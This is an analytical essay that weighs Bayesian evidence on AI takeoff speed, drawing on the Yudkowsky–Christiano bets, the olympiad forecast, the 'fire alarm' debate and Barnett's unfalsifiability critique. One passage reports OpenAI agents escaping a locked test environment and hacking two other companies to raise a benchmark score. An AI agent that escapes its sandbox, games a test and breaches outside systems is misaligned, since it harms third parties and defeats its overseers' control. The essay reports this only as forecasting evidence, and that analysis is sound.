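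A commenter objected that Hanson was treating the result as almost no evidence, although earlier game-playing programs had relied on a lot of hand-built knowledge and this one had replaced it with a simpler design. Hanson answered that he was treating it as the difference between having N simple general tools and having N + 1. That is a defensible way to weigh the result, but the same reasoning applies to gradual progress. If a leap in one narrow domain is almost no evidence about takeoff, so is a smooth curve in one narrow domain, and someone who reasons like Hanson cannot lower their credence in an abrupt takeoff much because of steady gains in chess ratings or image-recognition scores.

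In his 2021 conversations with Yudkowsky, Christiano instead disputed the size of the jump. Go programs had improved by roughly one "stone" (the gap between neighbouring amateur ranks) a year since 1980. The first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, which is about on trend. The later version that learned from self-play was another eight stones stronger. Christiano first estimated that it was five or six years ahead of trend. He then recalculated using Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. The program was about 3,200 points above the best of 2012, and at 200 points a year that is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of trend. He lowered this to about ten to account for extra hardware and for the way self-play exaggerates rating gaps.

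He set out to show that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump but ended up agreeing that it was large. Ten years is the bottom of the range that AI Impacts calls a moderate discontinuity. His remaining defence was that hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind did. He expects leaps to become much rarer as a technology becomes important and more people work on it. But he granted that if AI's ability to improve AI developed the way AlphaGo's successors did, takeoff would be extremely fast.

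After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's essay and commented that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. In his view, a simple standard design with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialised programs, then improved greatly within a year just from being made larger. He was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead, and a year after his comment he put GPT-3's lead at a year or two. The comparison works well for simplicity and generality, but less well for speed. Christiano pointed out that OpenAI had spent something like a hundred times more on GPT-3 than on GPT-2, and steady improvement in return for more spending is what we should expect if progress is gradual.

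### EfficientZero

In October 2021 Yudkowsky posted a link in his running conversation with Christiano and called it "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer", so he accepted that news could count against his view. Two weeks later he posted something he thought was much more important evidence for his view.

The program EfficientZero learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play, whereas MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, had trained on 200 million. Taken at face value, that is a 2,000-fold improvement. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI", because it concerned the kind of research he thought closest to AGI.

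The jump looked smaller on closer examination. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that a version of MuZero designed to reuse its old frames would have needed about four times as much practice to match EfficientZero. Christiano guessed that the two previous steps on this benchmark had been about four-fold and two-fold improvements, so another factor of four was ordinary. When Holden Karnofsky, who was following the exchange, asked why the argument hadn't stopped there, Yudkowsky agreed that a four-fold improvement over two years was standard for software and gave no reason to update.

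By late November Christiano could also report that DeepMind had just published similar results, so outsiders had not really overtaken it, and that it seemed never to have cared much about this measure. He conceded that if only one of these three dull findings had turned up, he would have had to move towards Yudkowsky's view. He argued that he should therefore gain some credit when all three turned up, and in general "every time something looks boring". Yudkowsky accepted this argument, which applies conservation of expected evidence. He wrote that Christiano had won "a Bayes point", and attributed part of his own mistake to the winner's curse of exciting news, since the results that look most dramatic are the most likely to be exaggerated.

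Yudkowsky had a better argument. Christiano might excuse a big jump on the grounds that few people had been working on the problem, but the research that leads to AGI might be neglected too, and then a jump could happen there for the same reason. Christiano agreed that his view depended on that research not being neglected. He expected anything close to transformative AI to attract far more work than language models did in 2021.

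### The mathematical olympiad forecast

Their one proper forecast was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for school pupils. In November 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. When told this, Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%. Christiano started at 4%, then looked through ten recent contests and found that solving four of the six problems had sometimes been enough for gold. Since an AI might get lucky in an easy year, he raised his probability of gold to 8%, but kept 4% for solving the hardest problem.

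In February 2022 Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, wrote down how he would react to each result. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, which is a factor of two, and no gold would earn Christiano an eighth of a bit. Both numbers follow from the forecasts:

| Result | Yudkowsky's probability | Christiano's probability | Christiano's ÷ Yudkowsky's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 16% | 8% | 0.5 |
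| No gold by 2025 | 84% | 92% | 1.1 |

Someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would therefore move to 67% for Yudkowsky after a gold, but only down to 48% without one. Even these updates may be too large. A commenter objected that neither man had thought about the question for very long, and that a factor of 1.05 was more sensible than 2. Christiano largely agreed and moved his advice about reweighting into a footnote.

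On the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano later set out his conditions for conceding. The AI had to exist before the 2025 contest, work within the contestants' four and a half hours a day, and earn the medal without partial credit. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal results. Each system solved five problems and failed on the sixth, which Christiano's rule identified as that year's hardest. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it.

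So Yudkowsky won by a factor of two. The problem the systems missed neither helps nor hurts him, because he never gave a number for it.

### Takeoff, or only the pace of progress?

The factor of two between two forecasters' probabilities is not necessarily the Bayes factor between two views of takeoff. But Christiano did say in advance how a gold would affect his view of takeoff: he might go from a 30% chance of a hard takeoff to 50%. That would raise his odds of a hard takeoff from 0.43 to 1, a Bayes factor of 0.43 for gradual over hard takeoff, which is slightly stronger evidence than the result of the bet. By conservation of expected evidence, if he thought a gold had a probability of 8%, four years without one should have lowered his 30% to about 28%.

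In the same post, he argues that the result would be little evidence about most of what they disagreed on. AI theorem proving had no trend to extrapolate, so a gold could not break one. A gold also could not show that crowded fields make leaps, because few people had worked on theorem proving, or that investors overlook valuable technology, because it was worth little money. He expected a gold to affect his timelines more directly, and said his probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%.

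The way Yudkowsky reached 16% also weakens its link to takeoff. He said he had looked at the Metaculus number and doubled it, without looking into the matter closely. He didn't derive it from the threshold or from recursive self-improvement. Other commenters on Christiano's post were more optimistic than Christiano, for their own reasons. One gave 30% on the intuition that the problem would be easier than people thought. Another, who had helped select problems for a similar contest, thought existing algebra programs could already handle most of the geometry and gave over 50% for the easiest combinatorics problems by 2024. A third guessed that most people in deep learning would go above 16%. If many people who didn't believe in abrupt takeoff thought a gold this likely, 8% is too low a likelihood for the gradual view as a whole, and the factor should be closer to 1.

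AI reached the gold medal in stages, and the surprise was mostly how fast it got there. When Christiano published the forecast, OpenAI had just announced a system that could solve two olympiad problems. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard, though they took up to three days on some problems. AI systems reached gold a year later, within the time limit. Christiano had said in 2022 that a bronze or a silver would not surprise him, and before the 2025 contest he wrote on the market page that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

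Still, his figure of 20 percentage points shouldn't be dismissed entirely, because he named it before he knew the result, and people write such numbers down so that they can't argue them away afterwards. Taken literally, his published numbers raise the credence from 30% to 50% for the medal, and then his revenue calculation, at a factor of 3.2, lowers it to 24%. The medal roughly halves the effect of the revenue on the odds. A more cautious reader would give both updates less weight.

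### Which jumps would have moved the gradualists?

More generally, when Yudkowsky asked Christiano in November 2021 what could seriously challenge his view before the strongest AI was obviously close, Christiano named big commercial applications that came from clever insights in fields where few people were working. For example, he would be really surprised if the Atari paper turned out to be the missing ingredient for useful robots, whereas events he had given a 10% chance only mildly surprised him. The largest applications since then, chatbots and coding assistants, came from well-funded companies that scaled up language models. This mostly fits his view, although in 2021 he had described language modelling as not yet very competitive.

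Hanson's case is harder to test because his 2017 reply named no jump that would change his mind. He thought the best evidence was how complicated strong, broad systems turn out to be, beginning with the human brain. A commenter who leaned towards Hanson suggested that he would move strongly towards Yudkowsky if long-run data showed AI gaining ability without gaining complexity. Language models arguably provided some of that data. But a simple design that improves smoothly with scale would meet this criterion without any jump, so the result would support Yudkowsky on the importance of simple designs but would be little evidence about the speed of takeoff.

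This test now applies to gradualists too. If they cite the smoothness of the aggregate measures as evidence for a gradual takeoff, they should count GPT-6 Astra's ability to solve problems without written reasoning as some evidence against it, because that ability probably arrived years ahead of the forecast. They can reply that this is one ability among many, or that the forecast was poor, but Yudkowsky could have said the same about every smooth curve since 2017.

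Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding bets on events that would favor Christiano's view. Yudkowsky listed some that would look much more like Christiano's world than his own: a four-year doubling of the world economy, ordinarily good programmers earning $10 million a year, or a $10 trillion training run. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers either, and he thought a training run of that size would come only after the decisive period. They found no clear disagreement about an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and that would soon either happen or not.

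### Replies to the test

A believer in abrupt takeoff can pass the test by holding that jumps below the threshold are equally likely on both views. Smooth progress then gives her no reason to lower her credence. But she also can't use AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 or the olympiad as evidence about takeoff speed, and anyone who became confident because of them should return to her earlier credence. This position is coherent, but Yudkowsky did not take it in 2017.

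He gave a more interesting reply when he conceded the point about EfficientZero. Even if progress is jerky, most weeks are uneventful. In that case, he wrote, Christiano would win "soft steady Bayes points in most weeks" and Yudkowsky would win back more of them once every year or two. An uneventful week and a sudden jump need not shift credence by the same amount, because conservation of expected evidence requires only that the shifts, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero.

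This is clearer when jumps are rarer. Suppose the probability of a jump in any one year is 4% if takeoff will be abrupt and 1% if it will be gradual. A jump still raises a 50% prior to 80%, as in the first example, but a year without one lowers it only to 49.2%. A critic who demands a large update after one year without a jump is therefore mistaken. Ten such years, if independent, lower the 50% prior to 42%.

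The small losses do add up, but they are easy to overlook. People write essays about a program that beats the world champion at Go, but rarely about a benchmark that rises by its usual amount, so someone who updates on the news will drift towards the abrupt view even if the evidence as a whole is neutral. The reply also implies that a long period without jumps would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky. If jumps that favour him should arrive every year and a half on average, five years without any would have a probability of less than 4% on his view, which would justify a large update towards his opponents' view.

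## Did the prediction that no alarm would precede AGI hold?

In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event short of a working AGI would convince everyone that AGI was near and that it was time to act. This prediction is firmer than most of what he wrote about the years before takeoff. It also looks vulnerable, because since 2023 many of the best-known people in AI have publicly warned that AI could kill everyone.

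### The smoke-filled room

The title alludes to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. When three real students sat together, nobody reported it in five of the eight groups, even once the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. If each of the three had been as likely to report the smoke as a lone student, and had decided independently, somebody would have reported it in 98% of the groups.

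Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless. Each student tries to seem calm while glancing at the others, and sees that they look calm too. He thinks a fire alarm removes the fear of embarrassment because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. An alarm in his sense is a signal that makes it socially acceptable to react, however weak it is as evidence of danger.

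Yudkowsky expected many signs of AGI before it arrived, but thought people would always be able to argue about what the signs meant. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran one. People outside the leading project know even less than Wright or Fermi did. Yudkowsky also thought that people discount AI achievements once they happen. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that chess needed less intelligence than they had supposed.

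Some leading scientists had said in print that they would believe AGI was close when they could see how to build it themselves, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI impressed them in conversation. Yudkowsky thought these things would happen only when AGI had more or less arrived.

He also made some riskier guesses. Any public panic would be a coincidence, triggered by a Hollywood film and focused on fairly trivial dangers. Heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles about how foolish it was to worry about the end of all life on Earth.

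### A two-year forecast

As evidence that experts cannot see far ahead, Yudkowsky described a conference panel of famous AI researchers who had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and the other named Winograd schemas.

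A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader can interpret only by knowing something about the world. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", it means the suitcase. Random guessing would score 50%. The panellist said that recent results were in the 50–60% range, and that nobody would reach 80 or 90% in two years with any technique. Within months a new system reached about 70%, and Yudkowsky remarked that the panellist might be feeling nervous with a year left.

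The panellist's two-year forecast held, but a three-year forecast would have failed. The deadline fell in late 2018 or early 2019. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original 285 problems scored 57.1% in 2018, and a version of the language model RoBERTa scored 90.1% in 2019. (The earlier 70% presumably came from a different set of problems.) *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) also dates scores above 90% to 2019.

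No robot could reliably handle the dishes by early 2019 either, so both researchers who made a prediction were correct. That is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's low opinion of expert foresight. His larger point was that most of the panel would not answer, and the speed of the Winograd result suggests that they were wise not to.

Experts' reactions to the result fit his account better. Researchers had promoted these schemas as a test of common sense, but *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) concludes that the successful systems had not demonstrated common sense and that the field needed harder tests. That conclusion was probably right. But a commenter on the LessWrong post *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models* objected that one can dismiss any achievement by deciding that the task was easier than it looked, and that doing so while still counting AI's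 failures violates conservation of expected evidence. Yudkowsky did count AlphaGo, which he took as a sign that existing methods were more general than he had thought.

### Do fires have fire alarms?

Grace (2021) disputed the fire alarm metaphor in *Beyond fire alarms*, written before any of the large public warnings. She doubted that alarms free people from embarrassment, even in a real fire. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among calm actors stayed where they were even though a smoke alarm was also ringing. In 1979, ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. She suspected that alarms mostly help by waking people or by making the building too noisy to stay in. Where people do file out, as in schools, they usually know that somebody in authority will be angry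 if they don't.

She also questioned whether fear of looking fearful explains the experiment. Students who had ignored the smoke said afterwards that they had taken it for steam, air-conditioning vapour or even a "truth gas", and that they had hardly noticed the other students. Grace finds it about as hard to wear a cape in public as to wear a heavy-duty mask, which suggests a general reluctance to stand out. The bystander effect is also weaker in some settings. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video footage of real public fights in which somebody intervened about 90% of the time, and more often when more people were watching. But a fight is much less ambiguous than smoke, and AI in 2017 was closer to the ambiguous case.

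Grace's main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about what happens without an alarm. He expected people to do nothing until the end, while she expected concern to build gradually as one person voiced a worry, another agreed, and somebody investigated. She could think of no single alarm for the hole in the ozone layer, the early experiments in splicing DNA, or climate change, but in each case a worried minority had grown until institutions acted. A company or government could also create an alarm by choosing a measurable warning sign in advance and agreeing what everyone would do when it appeared.

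By 2021, Yudkowsky had made a forecast that allowed very little change in what people could comfortably say until shortly before AGI, and Grace had made one that allowed a lot.

### The warnings of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Early signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. More than a thousand people signed within about a week, and eventually more than 30,000 did.

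On 1 May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most modern AI, announced that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, followed on 30 May with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

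None of Yudkowsky's riskier guesses survived this very well. The fear was of extinction, and products that anyone could try had triggered it. Three heads of major AI groups had publicly endorsed the fear rather than mocking it. Some others did mock it, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

The warnings had less effect on what laboratories and governments did. No leading laboratory agreed to the six-month pause. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared at Bletchley Park that AI might cause catastrophic harm. Fifteen months later, at a follow-up summit in Paris, the American vice-president told delegates that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration.

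### The warnings of 2026

The wave of 2026 began with an accident. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt to its new abilities.

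A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which called for new tools that can slow automated model development. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, 2026), more than 1,200 on the second (Nolan, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). They included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started his own company.

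Fewer people signed this letter than the 2023 pause letter, which anyone could sign, but these signatories were the people building the systems. They also asked for less, wanting the American government to help develop the means of slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. OpenAI endorsed the idea in similar terms. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

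### What kind of signal were they?

These events removed much of the embarrassment about worrying over AI that Yudkowsky said only a working AGI could remove. In 2017 a young researcher who talked about extinction risked looking like a crank. From May 2023 she could point to Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three laboratories, and she knew her colleagues had seen the same names. Grace had anticipated this. She thought a famous scientist declaring AI a problem would work more like an alarm than AlphaGo did, because the scientist would be taking responsibility for the judgment.

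Everyone who hears a fire alarm knows to leave the building. Yudkowsky suggested checking for this kind of agreement by imagining that the whole world gave AGI an even chance of arriving within some number of years and agreed on the right policy for that situation. If acting would then feel much easier, the lack of agreement is what holds people back now. By this standard there was no alarm in 2023 or in 2026. Before the July letter appeared, Amodei had also been warning against letting authoritarian governments build more powerful models than the United States, which is a reason not to slow down.

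The experts also did not converge on a date. When AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Those asked instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation said 121 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as proof that they had no real model of progress. A commenter who knew the survey confirmed a milder explanation, that the second group had first dated several particular jobs and may have felt obliged to put full automation later. In the 2023 survey, experts were clearly more alarmed but just as inconsistent. Their date for machines doing every task had moved 13 years closer in a single year, to 2047, while their date for machines taking over every occupation was still in the next century.

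The question-and-answer page *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes an alarm from a warning shot. Its example of a warning shot is an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Its example of an alarm is an AI winning a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, if most people had agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would follow soon. AI won that medal in 2025, but people had made no such agreement, and the medal prompted nothing comparable to the letters.

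Yudkowsky was therefore strictly right so far, since no sign has appeared that everyone accepts and knows how to answer. But he was wrong that people would stay in roughly the same state of mind until almost the end, and Grace's ratchet describes 2017–2026 much better. He also misjudged the obstacle. By 2026 Altman could say in public, with little embarrassment, that AI might have to slow down. Altman's difficulty, as Axios describes it, is a prisoner's dilemma: each laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone only falls behind. An enforceable agreement might remove that problem, while an alarm would not. The July letter can be read as a request to build such an agreement in advance, much as Grace had recommended.

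### What the alarms imply about takeoff

Yudkowsky's argument hardly depends on takeoff speed, so someone who expected a gradual takeoff could have accepted the whole essay in 2017. Embarrassment keeps people quiet about a fire whether it will spread in a minute or an hour, and Wright's bad forecast came just before the airplane, which took decades to change how people travelled.

Takeoff speed affects how many occasions for alarm there are and how useful an alarm is. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, once proposed watching for "canaries", achievements that would show AGI was approaching. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains the reply that canaries help only if they come well before AGI. In Christiano's picture, weaker AI transforms the world before AGI arrives, so people would have years of conspicuous canaries.

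In 2025 Shlegeris criticised a MIRI text for passing over the possibility of a gradual takeoff. He argued that if AI about as good as people at most skilled work exists for several years before AI that is far better, everyone will see that AI matters enormously, and human-level AI "might be a fire alarm" for superintelligence. This is consistent with the wording of Yudkowsky's essay, which exempted a working AGI from the prediction. Such an alarm would leave years to respond if takeoff is gradual, but any alarm would come too late if takeoff is abrupt.

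The alarm that would best separate the two views has therefore not had its chance to ring. The warnings of 2023 and 2026 came earlier, and they were probably only slightly more likely if takeoff will be gradual. Suppose that AI has already become commercially important, as both sides now know. The following invented numbers seem reasonable for what people would then see before AGI:

| Before AGI | Probability, gradual view | Probability, abrupt view | Bayes factor | A 50% credence in abrupt takeoff becomes |
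|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prominent warnings | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 64% |
| Prominent warnings, no agreed response | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 48% |
| An alarm in Yudkowsky's sense | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 33% |

The lower rows are slightly more likely under the gradual view because weaker systems have longer to frighten people and can cause accidents that everyone survives. Warnings are still likely under the abrupt view, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have impressed Hinton whatever came later. Events so far belong in the middle row, which is almost no evidence for either view.

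The warnings would have been stronger evidence for someone who fixed her probabilities in 2017, before she knew that AI would become a large industry. That year, Yudkowsky put "a significant chunk" of probability on little being visible outside a secret project until the equivalent of Hiroshima, a scenario that fits the abrupt view much better than the gradual one. Suppose she gave AI a 0.9 chance of becoming a conspicuous industry before AGI on the gradual view and 0.5 on the abrupt view, and gave prominent warnings only a 0.1 chance if it did not. The factor for the warnings is then about 1.7, which lowers a 50% credence in the abrupt view to 37%. But nearly all of this comes from the existence of the industry, so the factor is 1.1 for anyone who has already updated on AI's revenue.

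Yudkowsky's prediction can also be used to argue for an abrupt takeoff, but the dates make that argument hard to believe. He wrote that it might become acceptable to call AGI ten or fifteen years away only in the "last couple of years or months". If he is right, the freedom with which people now discuss short timelines implies that AGI is very close, which would leave too little time for a four-year doubling of world output. However, people in AI have discussed short timelines openly since Hinton left Google more than three years ago, which is already longer than a couple of years.

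## Should a theory that forbids nothing before a threshold get a lower prior?

In the examples so far, the prior credence in abrupt takeoff was often 50% or 60%. Some critics argue that this is too high because the abrupt view predicts so little about the years before the threshold.

### The charge

In 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy for getting the world to shut down the development of advanced AI. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who had worked on AI forecasting, replied that MIRI's people rarely make novel predictions about events before the disaster they expect, so their theories look unfalsifiable. He understood several of them to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world pauses AI development. His own figure was below 20%. He argued that anyone whose model supports such sweeping and confident claims should be able to use it to make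 earlier predictions that other people could check.

Barnett was attacking an argument about extinction in which abrupt takeoff is only one step. In his summary, someone builds a unified AI with its own goals, the AI improves itself until it can do almost anything, its goals turn out to be almost unrelated to the ones its makers intended, and it kills everyone.

The fullest version of the charge came a year later in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. All three reviewers are founders of Mechanize, an AI company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the answer. They called a theory of how training shapes AI "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, though they thought it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from an existing superintelligence.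 They added that Yudkowsky and Soares had not foreseen language models or how easy it would be to make them friendly, and had then said their theories were compatible with both all along. They thought this method was closer to theology than to science.

They also objected to the sharp line the book draws between a time when AI is too weak to kill everyone and a time when it is too strong to stop. Microsoft is somewhere in between, since nobody could easily shut it down and it could not easily conquer the world. They expect AIs to pass through the same middle region, where people can notice problems and correct them. One can accept this argument for a gradual takeoff without thinking the abrupt view untestable.

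The reviewers' two main complaints about Yudkowsky and Soares's theory don't fit together well. They argue that the theory has no testable consequences for present systems, but also that it would most naturally lead us to expect today's AIs to plot to kill everyone, which people rarely catch them doing. If the theory predicts such plots, their rarity is evidence against it, and it was testable. The reviewers could answer that the natural version failed the test and a looser version replaced it. They leave open whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or had always made claims loose enough to fit anything. The difference matters because vagueness and reinterpretation call for different corrections to a credence.

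### What vagueness costs

Vagueness lowers a theory's likelihoods. Yudkowsky has compared probability to a lump of clay that a person must distribute over the possible outcomes, so spreading it over all of them leaves little on each. Suppose a vague theory gives each of ten possible outcomes a probability of 0.1, while a sharper rival gives one of them 0.5. If that outcome happens, the Bayes factor is 5 in favour of the rival. If the two theories started at 50% each, credence in the vague one falls to 17%.

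A critic may want to cut the prior as well, on the grounds that a theory which forbids nothing deserves less credence. If she first halves it from 50% to 25% and then applies the factor of 5, she ends at 6%, but she has penalized the theory twice for being vague. The factor of 5 already accounts for all of the vagueness, as we can see by treating the vague theory as ten precise theories, each certain of a different outcome and each with a prior of 5%. The observed outcome rules out nine of them. The remaining one keeps its 5 points and the rival keeps half of its 50, or 25. The vague theory's share is therefore 5 out of 30, or 17%, the same result as applying the factor of 5 to the original 50% prior.

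The cut is also wrong because it comes before any evidence. Let the rival spread its remaining 0.5 evenly over the other nine outcomes:

| What happens | Chance beforehand | Credence in the vague theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome the rival favoured | 30% | 17% |
| One of the other nine | 70% | 64% |

The weighted average is 50%, as conservation of expected evidence requires. A vague theory loses a lot of credence if its rival's bold forecast comes true and gains credence if the forecast fails. Nobody can know in advance that vagueness will lower the theory's credence on balance.

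A theory described as forbidding nothing before a threshold can still make precise predictions. The smooth version of the abrupt view gives the same probabilities as the gradual view until AI reaches the threshold, so its holders could forecast next year's time horizon as precisely as any gradualist. Someone who lowers this version's prior for making no distinctive predictions before the threshold should also lower the gradual view's, because its predictions for that period are no more distinctive.

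Christiano's calculation from AI revenue is a proper likelihood penalty, so anyone who has applied it has already lowered their credence in the abrupt view because that view is vague about revenue.

### Grounds for a lower prior

A critic can still defend a low prior, but she needs a reason other than vagueness, such as complexity. Someone who gives each step of a four-step argument an 80% probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened, would give the conclusion only 41%. Defenders of MIRI reply that its argument depends less on a chain of steps than Barnett suggested. One commenter reported that Soares thinks his case has several independent routes to disaster. A former MIRI researcher thought Barnett's summary was fair, but said the outcome would still be bad if many of its details changed.

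"Abrupt takeoff after smooth progress" cannot be more probable than "abrupt takeoff", because it adds a condition. If a defender of abrupt takeoff switches to the smooth version after seeing the evidence, that version still has only the prior it had before, which was 24 of abrupt takeoff's 60 points in the example that introduced Bayes' rule.

Retreats of this kind are sometimes legitimate. If the Earth moves around the Sun, as Copernicus held, the stars should appear to shift slightly over a year. Nobody saw them shift, and he answered that they were too far away. *Falsificationism Unfalsified*, a defence of the philosopher Karl Popper, calls this a good criticism of the test, because nobody then knew how far away the stars were and there was no reason to favour the original guess. On this point, his theory and the stationary-Earth theory were at the time unfalsifiable against each other.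 If better instruments had still found no shift, Copernicus could even have said that the stars were ten times farther away. Astronomers measured the shift in 1838.

Even with that answer, a Copernican who had spread her credence over many possible distances to the stars would have lost some confidence in the theory each time a better instrument found no shift. She would have lost none only if she had expected enormous distances from the start.

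Yudkowsky has defended a similar move. Discussing his early writing on recursive self-improvement with Ngo in September 2021, he said he had always meant self-improvement as a way for AGI to advance much further once it had got far enough, and had never claimed it was how AI would reach human-level generality. Using far more computing power had brought powerful abilities earlier, so he thought he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that the argument depended on an unstated assumption that nothing else would make it less relevant, and that this made it incorrect. Yudkowsky agreed, and said people should learn to state such premises explicitly.

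Yudkowsky has some support in the 2008 debate, where he allowed years for bringing an AI up to the critical point. But adding the unstated premise still lowers the theory's prior. Someone who holds the view with that premise today should give it the prior it deserved in 2008, not all the credence she then gave the version without it.

The record of similar claims is another reason for a low prior, and probably the best one. Barnett thought the history of technology made extinction improbable from the outset. AI Impacts' finding that at most about a third of technological trends contain a large robust jump is similar evidence about takeoff. Such records would justify a low prior even if believers in an abrupt takeoff had made dozens of precise forecasts.

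A person's reluctance to make forecasts is also evidence, but mainly about that person. Kokotajlo, who defended MIRI against Barnett, pointed out that fortune-tellers and pundits deliberately avoid predictions that differ from what their listeners already expect. He thought MIRI did this less than the average intellectual, but more than some others who work on AI risk. Yudkowsky's forecasting record, including 1a3orn's verdict that Hanson had done slightly better, should therefore matter more to someone who believes in an abrupt takeoff because Yudkowsky does than to someone who believes in it for her own reasons.

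### Is the end easier to predict than the middle?

In another conversation in late 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had predicted, around 2008–2015, what abilities AI would have before AGI. Yudkowsky said that none came to mind, and that on his model this was "not particularly something I am supposed to know", apart from rare flashes of predictability. He has also argued that endpoints are easier to predict than the points on the way. Barnett called this a cop-out, because the points on the way are usually easier to forecast.

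In the thread under Barnett's comment, people offered examples of endpoints that are easier to predict than the path to them. A person playing the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can predict losing to it. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Because birds fly, Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would too, centuries before anyone built a working flying machine.

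Barnett granted that such cases exist. Chemists can predict how a reaction ends because theory and experiment both show that it settles into an equilibrium. He had seen no comparable reason to expect one particular end state after AGI regardless of how people built it. The chess example seemed to him to assume its conclusion, because it treats humanity and the AIs as opponents in a game that only one can win and assumes that the AI wants to win.

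Another participant argued, more moderately, that people who can predict an outcome don't need to know everything that happens before it, but can usually make some predictions about that period from their theory. A climate scientist who forecasts 2100 can't give tomorrow's weather, but she has figures for 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand, even if she can't say what colour it is.

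The example of the radioactive atom supports this view better than it supports Yudkowsky's. A half-life of one minute gives a definite probability that the atom will survive to any given time. It has only about one chance in a thousand of lasting ten minutes, so anyone who has watched it for that long should seriously doubt the half-life. People who forecast an abrupt takeoff seldom give a comparable probability that AI will reach a given revenue or time horizon before takeoff begins, which is why Christiano had to supply a range himself.

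Ngo had raised a related question in the September conversation when he asked which successful predictions expected utility theory had made. Under this theory, an agent weighs each outcome by how much it wants that outcome and how likely it is. Yudkowsky expects powerful AI to behave this way, and much of his pessimism rests on that expectation. He answered that people overlook the predictions of deep theories because they already know them from common sense. For example, evolutionary psychology predicts that people enjoy sex, but this doesn't impress anyone.

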